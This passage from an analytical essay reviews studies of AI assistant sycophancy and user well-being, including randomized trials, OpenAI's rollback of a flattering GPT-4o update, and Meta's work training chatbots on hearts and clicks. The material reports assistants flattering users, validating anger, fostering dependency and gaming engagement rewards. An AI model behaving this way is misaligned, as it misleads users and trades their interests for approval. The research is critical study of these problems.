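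Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which is good evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery. Ordinary assistants may already be close to the level of flattery that users rate highest, though that level could still be higher than the one that serves people best. The tasks also came mostly from economics, and someone dividing money with a stranger has less need to hear that they are a good person than someone who has just hurt a friend.

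### Are the intentions only what participants thought they should say?

The measure of intention to apologise is itself a self-report, which demand characteristics could distort. Participants rated statements such as "I should apologize for what happened" after eight turns with an assistant that treated their behaviour as unjustified, so it was obvious which answer would fit the conversation. They were also rating what they thought they should do, which is not quite the same as what they planned to do.

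The size of the effect doesn't settle whether participants were responding to hints about the study's purpose. In the real conflicts, the assistant's approval changed willingness to repair the conflict by about 0.26 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.21 that Coles and colleagues found for explicit hints. In the imagined conflicts the effect was about 0.85, larger than most hints produce, but those participants were playing a role and may have treated the assistant's verdict as part of it.

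Two facts make the objection less convincing. Each participant used only one version of the assistant, so they couldn't easily work out what the researchers were comparing. They were also recruited through Prolific, and Prolific participants barely responded to hints in the experiments by Woodley and colleagues.

More direct evidence comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the approving assistant. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version adding that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The banners gave people who wanted to please the researchers a clear cue to distrust the assistant and be readier to apologise.

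The warnings lowered ratings. Trust in the assistant's integrity fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's wish to use it again fell by 0.11 to 0.15. But neither warning significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The confidence intervals rule out an increase in willingness to repair of more than about 0.17 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect of approval.

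If participants had reported their intentions mainly to suit the researchers, the banners should have changed those intentions at least as much as they changed the ratings. The banners changed intentions less, so demand characteristics probably don't explain the whole effect on intentions. They may still explain part of it, since some participants may have thought the researchers expected the assistant to do harm and answered accordingly. The experiment also shows that a fall in ratings doesn't prove that users have become harder to mislead.

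### After the session ends

The researchers assigned assistants at random, so the differences between groups in ratings and intentions are effects of the assistants, even if nobody knows who was right in each conflict. But the researchers can't tell from a single session whether anyone was better or worse off later. A person may intend to apologise and never do so, or may refuse at first, then cool down overnight and apologise. An apology may also fail to mend the relationship. The conflicts participants discussed were also in the past, and some may have been settled long before the session.

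Contacting the same participants a month later would not have isolated the conversation's lasting effects. At the end of the session, the researchers told everyone that the assistant's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgement of their behaviour. This was responsible, but it means that any later difference would reflect both the conversation and the correction. To study lasting effects, researchers need to observe repeated use over a longer period, as in the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

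### Better-rated advice and the same donations

Maier and colleagues measured behaviour directly by having participants enter a lottery for £97 and decide in advance how much of any winnings they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they would have.

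| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (rating, 1–7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Trustworthy (rating, 1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Convincing (rating) | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Average donation (behaviour) | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The AI scored 0.9 to 1 standard deviation higher on each of these ratings, so its average rating was higher than about four in five ratings of human advisers. Participants also reported that the AI had changed their minds somewhat more. Yet donations in the two groups differed by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

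The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on donations. Compared with no advice, the AI could have lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1. The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is more informative. The data were about five times as likely if there was no difference between them as under the alternative the researchers tested.

The AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts, which helps to explain the result. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and people suggested £35.90. When the researchers asked the same model directly what to do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, so it had adapted to the user in conversation. The ratings probably reflected how the advisers made their case. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for people, and more often gave facts about the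 charity and reasons for its suggestion.

Participants may have been right to rate this advice more highly. Someone can learn useful facts from advice and still donate the same amount, and there was no correct amount to donate. The study shows that people can rate some advice much higher than other advice and still act much the same, or exactly the same, after either. It does not show that the better-rated advice served them worse.

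### Assistants that are always wrong

Researchers can check whether people recognise bad advice by using questions with correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

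The main measure was whether the student switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, a behaviour with little at stake. Afterwards, students rated the assistant and reported how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, which is a measure of intention. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
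|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Would follow its advice (1–7), with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Switched, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Would follow its advice (1–7), without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. Students estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this suspicion did not affect their choices, and the difference in their willingness to follow its advice was not statistically significant. In the survey, students distinguished good assistants from bad ones much better when they had seen the correct answers.

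A third experiment, with 420 students, confirmed the result under harder conditions. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and used a final question that each student had answered correctly and with confidence. With feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, a conversation persuaded 42% of students and a message that only named the answer persuaded 17%, so students were not simply doing as they were told.

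In the last experiment, which provided feedback, people recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. The AI persuaded them in 83% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 65%, and people rated the AI as more persuasive and likeable. Higher ratings went with greater influence here, unlike in the donation study. One likely reason is that these advisers were trying to change people's answers, whereas both kinds of adviser in the donation study recommended about the same amount.

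Flattery was also associated with influence. When the AI disagreed with someone, the odds that they switched to its answer were about 2.5 times as high if its first message flattered them. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

The switching rates are not estimates for everyday use, because these assistants had instructions to persuade and a normal assistant is rarely wrong five times in a row. The need for feedback is more likely to apply outside the experiments. Across the four experiments, when people had been 90% confident in their original answer, the AI was 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued against it. At 50% confidence, the advantage was only about one point. People often ask for advice because they are unsure, and on a question such as whether to call a sister, nobody shows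 them the correct answer afterwards.

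## Trials that follow assistants' users for weeks

One-session experiments end too early to measure a conversation's later effects. Several newer trials followed participants for between five days and six weeks. Most of them recorded ratings or mood right after each conversation and later asked broader questions about participants' lives, so researchers could compare the immediate and later results for the same people and the same assistants.

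### A friendlier assistant over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of what happens when an assistant tries to befriend its users. A "relationship-seeking" assistant jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have its own experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. Kirk also led PRISM-X, a separate trial.

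The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B while it wrote. Adding the whole vector made the model very friendly, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They also added and subtracted half the vector, which gave them five versions including the unaltered model. At these strengths, the vector barely affected the model's knowledge or reasoning, but its scores on standard tests of sycophancy rose steeply as it became friendlier.

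The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each to one version of the assistant, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. But the lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more. A one-day test would have overestimated the later lead almost threefold. People liked a half dose of friendliness best, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in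 2025 was already more than halfway to that dose.

Participants who discussed emotional topics also marked their mood on a grid just before and after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions left them 2.53 percentage points more positive than the relationship-avoiding ones. The two groups' trends suggest that this advantage narrowed by about 1.5 points over the month.

Everyone completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and contact with friends and family before the first conversation and after the last. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Despite twenty small lifts in mood, the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve either score. They changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04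 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even the small benefit of 0.15 standard deviations that psychotherapy clients gain when their therapists receive progress feedback.

Unlike the ratings of appeal, the ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points between the friendly and formal versions, and the difference stayed about the same all month. In this trial, a company would have reached the right conclusion on the first day by asking whether the assistant was helpful, but not by asking whether it was engaging.

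People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or policy debates did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people from a second study who had talked to the assistant only once, a month earlier. Those who had discussed emotions for a month fared about the same as these people, and the policy debaters fared better. The researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

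### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may still strongly want to play long after it has stopped being fun. A user's rating of how engaging a conversation was measures liking, while their decision to come back is closer to a measure of wanting.

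Kirk and colleagues measured wanting each week by asking how far people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the friendlier versions, even though people rated those versions less engaging over time. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future. People in every group came to feel less understood by the assistant.

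Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the assistant and the payment for taking part. The payment was the same for everyone, so losing it can't explain why sadness was greater with the friendlier versions. But a rise concentrated in the final week is weaker evidence of growing attachment than a steady rise would have been.

The researchers also tracked how much each participant liked and wanted the assistant over time. Both rose for 45% of participants. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Relationship-seeking versions of the assistant produced about 4 more people with this pattern in every 100 than relationship-avoiding ones, and about 9 more when the conversations were also emotional. These figures are not rates of addiction, because the researchers classified people by the direction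 of each trend, however slight.

Talking to an AI can make people more willing to do so again even if they don't rate its support above a person's. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would prefer to tell a person or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support above a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, regardless of their original preference.

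Shi and colleagues found a similar shift in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only if the conversations were personal.

Companies often use return visits as evidence that a product serves its users. If users can come to want an assistant more while liking it less, with no change in their health, then the link that Meta's engineers found between hearts and return visits is weak evidence that users benefited.

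### Advice that people follow

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults each hold one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o in July 2025. Most chose a problem with their health, career or relationships and received advice on it. The versions of the model that gave advice differed in how cautious and specific they were and in whether they had personal information about the user. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

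At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, including 62% of people with the most severe problems. In the hobby group, which had also received suggestions from the model, 59.5% said the same. Participants' intention to follow the advice, stated immediately after the chat, was a good predictor of whether they later reported doing so. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve that prediction.

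The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to each group's starting score (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up the difference was 0.02, and its interval included zero.

Here the immediate measure made personal advice look worse than small talk, but the later measure showed no difference. The bias ran the other way in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the immediate measures made the friendlier assistant look better than it later proved to be. Talking about an unhappy marriage for twenty minutes will probably leave someone in a lower mood than talking about gardening, however good the advice. An assistant trained on mood after the chat could therefore learn to steer people away from discussing their problems.

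Unlike exposure therapy patients, who also feel bad at first, the people who received advice from GPT-4o were not much better off later. Part of the initial gap came from a temporary rise in the hobby group's well-being, so the advice may have lowered well-being by less than 0.09 or not at all.

People who reported following advice about a problem had improved more by the follow-up than those who had not, and they answered about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. The hobby group, which served as the control, showed the same pattern. Without that comparison, a company could have wrongly concluded that its advice worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who say they followed advice also tend to say they feel better.

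Luettgau and colleagues had no comparison group that went without conversations, so they could not tell whether both kinds of chat had helped a little. A large shared benefit is unlikely, because well-being had returned to roughly its starting level in both groups. The result also applies to an unusually safe assistant, since a filter replaced potentially harmful messages (0.09% of the total) before participants saw them.

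### Effects on other relationships

An assistant could also affect how people feel about friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a three-week trial that recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. Researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each about a questionable decision such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

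To make the neutral assistant, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply and then remove any validating language from it. Comparing this version with the sycophantic one isolates the effect of approval, which Cheng and colleagues could not do because they compared approval with disapproval.

After the sessions, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood, were in a better mood, found the conversations more helpful and were more determined to act on the advice than those with the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, so in this respect the sycophantic assistant's appeal did not fade as the relationship-seeking assistant's had. Asking users about helpfulness would not have corrected the ratings here, although it would have in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

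The group using the sycophantic assistant was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). It also came closer to preferring the assistant over friends and family for personal advice. But the two groups reported spending about the same amount of time with other people, and they did not differ in intellectual humility or in how well they felt others understood them.

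The researchers' explanation is that an assistant's effortless understanding makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to lower satisfaction, though the researchers didn't vary the gap directly. Another possible explanation is that the assistant turned users against the people they discussed. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after one conversation.

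The drop in satisfaction deserves some caution. The researchers planned to measure it, but only as an exploratory outcome, and 0.20 standard deviations is about the average effect of hinting at a study's purpose. Participants did not know which version they had, so hints are a less likely cause. The group without an assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly comparison can't show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or the neutral assistant raised it.

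*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, including those with friends and family. One version of the assistant had no information about the user, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

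Participants noticed the personalisation, but it hardly changed their opinions. With each session, all three groups felt closer to the assistant and rated it more competent and useful, at about the same pace. Personalisation didn't affect regret about sharing information or people's confidence in their own abilities. After five days, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Those whose assistant had the questionnaire profile were more comfortable asking experts than those with the impersonal version were.

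Every participant used an assistant, so the rising ratings could partly come from answering the same questions five days in a row. The analysis also left out the roughly 10% of people who dropped out, and those who stayed may have liked the assistant more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory of earlier chats had no effect on ratings or health. Luettgau and colleagues did find a small effect from personal information, which raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their well-being at follow-up, though not beyond that of the hobby group.

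How long people talk to an assistant may matter more than which version they use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, analysed what appears to be the same 28-day study that Shi and colleagues used. Neither the topic of conversation nor the choice between text and voice had a significant effect on loneliness from week to week. People who talked for longer each day became slightly lonelier and socialised slightly less. But participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad week may both feel lonelier and talk more.

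### Gains from a well-being app

The most favourable results come from a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks about users' moods and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting a friend. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list, and asked those with the app to use it at least two days a week.

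By the sixth week, positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group. Loneliness had fallen in both groups, but faster among students with the app. Their sense of belonging and resilience had also improved more, and their mindfulness had not declined as it had among students on the waiting list. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative mood did not differ significantly between the groups.

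Several points count in the app's favour. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, published their data and included students who hardly used the app. Dropout was similar in the two groups. Loneliness and belonging improved as well as mood, and the gains lasted for weeks. The app also directs users back to other people, a feature that a developer would have no reason to add if the only aim were a pleasant assistant.

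The design leaves other explanations open. Students with the app knew they had it and had heard the researchers describe it as "science-based", while students on the waiting list received nothing new. Two of the six researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares, although the other three ran the recruitment and data collection. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that demand characteristics or a general sense of support could account for some of the effects.

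If the students had been trying to please the researchers, they would probably have reported less anxiety and stress too, but they didn't. This is some evidence against demand characteristics, though students who were told about a well-being app may have expected it to lift their mood more than relieve their anxiety. The researchers also tested more than a dozen outcomes, and many of the significant p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, so one or two of the gains could be due to chance.

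UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each student either texted daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. On day 15, however, only those who had texted another student reported being less lonely than at the start, and the chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

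This is the pattern of short-term relief without a later benefit. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) describes the result more cautiously, as initial evidence that a human peer may be more effective.

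The researchers also noted who kept up the routine after the study ended. Students paired with another student were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. Continued use therefore ranked the activity that had reduced loneliness first, but it also ranked the chatbot above the journal, even though the two did not differ in their effect on loneliness.

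| Trial | People and comparison | Schedule | Immediate result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults; relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding versions | 20 conversations in 4 weeks | Friendlier versions more engaging (+11 points, later +4); mood +2.53 | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults; personal advice or hobby chat | One conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Well-being lower after advice than after hobby chat | No difference in well-being |
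| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 US adults; sycophantic, challenging, neutral or no AI | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Sycophantic version rated more helpful than neutral | Social satisfaction 0.19 points lower than with neutral version |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults; two kinds of personalisation or none | 5 conversations in 5 days | Closeness and usefulness rose equally in all groups | No effect of personalisation on regret |
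| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students; app or waiting list | 6 weeks | Not reported | Better mood and less loneliness; no difference in depression, anxiety or stress |
| UBC Psychology | 296 students; chatbot, fellow student or journal | Daily for 2 weeks | Less negative mood with chatbot than with journal | Chatbot no better than journal for loneliness |

### When the later outcome is also a self-report

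Participants reported nearly all the later results in the table themselves, on questionnaires. People can overstate their recovery out of politeness, as the hello-goodbye effect in psychotherapy shows, and someone who has talked to a chatbot for a month may want to believe the time was well spent. Such answers distort a comparison if one group has more reason than the other to answer favorably.

Active controls reduce the effect of participants' expectations by giving the comparison group its own activity. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to a chatbot on the same schedule and learned the trial's purpose only at the end, so expectations about AI should have been similar across the versions. A waiting list does not control for expectations in this way. The difference in controls may help explain why Flourish seemed to reduce loneliness and Sam did not, but the two chatbots also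 worked differently.

An active control works best if people don't know which group they are in. *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week, double-blind trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. The 160 participants used either a version with generative AI or an older version that followed fixed rules, and neither they nor the researchers knew who had which. Blinding is harder when the alternatives look different. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression used either a therapy app or a digital workbook for six weeks, and they could all see which they had.

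*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used a therapy chatbot, people who used ordinary ChatGPT and people who only completed the questionnaires. The third group was included because comparing two treatments can't show whether either is better than nothing. With 185 people in total, though, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about a third of a standard deviation, as large as the effect of Flourish on mood.

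Researchers can also record what people do. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the assistant or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% did it. People who had used the assistant for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had used it once. But the friendlier versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes overall than the formal ones, so this test is better evidence that attachment grows with use than that friendliness causes it.

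Transcripts can contradict what people report. In the Google DeepMind trial, participants with and without personalisation described their conversations as equally intimate. But Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in the messages and found that the number rose faster among people whose assistant remembered earlier chats. The researchers also told participants that a bonus depended on their answers, then had them judge the assistant's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions.

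All these behaviours concern attachment, disclosure or reliance, and none shows that a person's life went better. Even the finding that three quarters of people followed GPT-4o's advice relies on self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Follow-up was also short. Only Luettgau and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues in their one-conversation study, questioned people weeks after they last used the assistant. The other trials took their final measurements at or near the end of use. By comparison, the harm from debriefing people after road accidents was still visible three years later.

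General questionnaires can miss a lasting outcome even if every answer is honest. A woman who stopped speaking to her sister after a chat could score the same for anxiety and loneliness as she did a month earlier, particularly if she has a partner and close friends. The well-being scales in these trials did not measure whether the quarrel, job or illness people discussed with the assistant turned out well.

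## Records from deployed assistants at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

People in these trials talked to an assistant because researchers had asked them to, whereas users of a commercial assistant bring their own problems and rate an answer only when they feel like it. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published evidence about these ratings. OpenAI explained why it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. Two teams at Meta described how they used people's clicks to train chatbots, and researchers at Anthropic looked at which conversations with Claude received a thumbs-up.

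### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The company tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

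The combined model then generally did well on offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

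Expert testers also chatted with the model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI decided that these impressions did not outweigh good test results and satisfied users, and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

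Besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. A single reply to a woman asking about a quarrel with her sister could have done all of this.

In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, including the use of thumbs ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", OpenAI wrote, and had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

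Changes that seem harmless individually can add up. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering reply 1 point less than a frank one, and each of two new signals gives the flattering reply 0.6 points more. With either new signal alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.4 points, so testing the signals one at a time would not reveal the problem. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training makes it more common.

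OpenAI had been blunter in its first statement, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training, so the April update may have increased their influence instead of introducing them. OpenAI didn't report the most informative experiment in either statement, which would be training the same update without the new thumbs signal to see whether the model still became sycophantic. The episode is fairly good evidence that ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but it can't show how much.

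The OpenAI case is stronger evidence about ratings as a test. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and it withdrew it within days. The new reward and the A/B test both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test was not an independent check. The testers' unease was a better guide than the ratings, but a single case doesn't show how reliable such unease is. If testers often have doubts about updates that later prove harmless, acting on every doubt would block good updates too.

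### OpenAI's promises and the 2026 Model Spec

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more influence. Problems with a model's behaviour would be a reason to block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.

Asking people later would catch some advice that turns out badly, but their later satisfaction can also mislead, as it did with the men in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study.

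*SpecEval* (2025) points out that the update made GPT-4o do something already prohibited by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Model Spec's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond after learning relevant facts, seeing overlooked consequences or having time to think. For example, someone who wants to send an angry email might later regret it. The model can mention this, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as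 the user's decision.

By this standard, the soothing reply about the quarrel was poor because it left out how the sister might interpret several days of silence. The passage is also a partial answer to the charge that looking beyond a user's approval is paternalistic, since the user still decides.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This knowledge could help an assistant give advice that fits someone's life, but it could also help the assistant learn what flatters that person, as some assistants did in training with simulated users.

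The new text's effect on ChatGPT is unclear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Because the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, it doesn't establish how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now count in training.

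### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues, one of the two Meta teams, ran a cleaner experiment than OpenAI's update by training three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts predicted continued use slightly better. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

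Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the high weight by 28%. Because hearts are rare, a 28% rise means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The training also affected replies beyond those few messages, and when the researchers read the replies, the most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. The count of hearts doesn't measure what the many users who left none thought of that tone.

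The new versions earned more hearts, but a separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, scored their replies as less helpful, with a larger drop at the higher weight. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. One likely reason is that users seldom add a heart when the assistant refuses a request, even rightly, so the model that predicted hearts gave some justified refusals low scores. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the assistant began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

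Across ten versions of the assistant that had not trained directly on hearts, the average heart prediction had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts in live tests. After training on hearts, hearts rose as predicted but helpfulness did not, although the two were generally correlated. Han and colleagues attribute this to competition between goals, since more training effort on hearts leaves less for everything else. They advise companies to combine predicted hearts with checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety, because predicted hearts alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

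### Four biases in users' clicks

The other Meta team decided against using clicks as a direct reward. It works on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, seven of them from before the public launch in July 2024. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' next actions, such as clicking thumbs-up, adding a heart or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It found four biases in these signals.

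The engineers call the first one delayed feedback. Users tend to click on the final answer and not on the clarifying question that improved it, so a model trained on those clicks learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions. An assistant trained this way would get no credit for asking the woman what she wanted to happen with her sister.

People often click a rating at the end of a conversation, so the closing thanks, flattery and good wishes get credit for the whole exchange. Meta's engineers believed this ending bias reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The sign-off "Bye! Sending Love!" may be another example of the bias, since Han and colleagues noticed that people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly.

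The third bias comes from differences in the ratio of positive to negative reactions between kinds of chat. Suppose 80% of reactions are positive in one kind of chat and 40% in another, and both kinds are equally common. Always guessing "positive" would be right 60% of the time. A model that recognised only the kind of chat would be right 70% of the time, without learning anything about what makes a good reply.

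Earlier conversation also confounds ratings, because a user who is already pleased will probably click thumbs-up on whatever comes next. The prediction model therefore relies too much on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the latest reply.

Of the four biases, delayed feedback and ending bias are probably the most dangerous in training. A bonus for a popular kind of chat, or for a user's good mood, acts much like a constant bias, because every reply to the same prompt gets it, unless one reply steers the chat towards a more popular subject. A bonus for long or flattering replies is a differential bias, so training makes those replies more common. *CharacterFlywheel* gives no figures for any of the four, so their relative size is unknown.

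The engineers still used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation to help choose training examples in a step called rejection sampling. In this step, a model writes several replies to a prompt, and the best one becomes an example for the next round of fine-tuning if its score is high enough. Because the step only selects from replies that existing models already write, it can amplify a bias less than many steps of reinforcement learning could. The engineers regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

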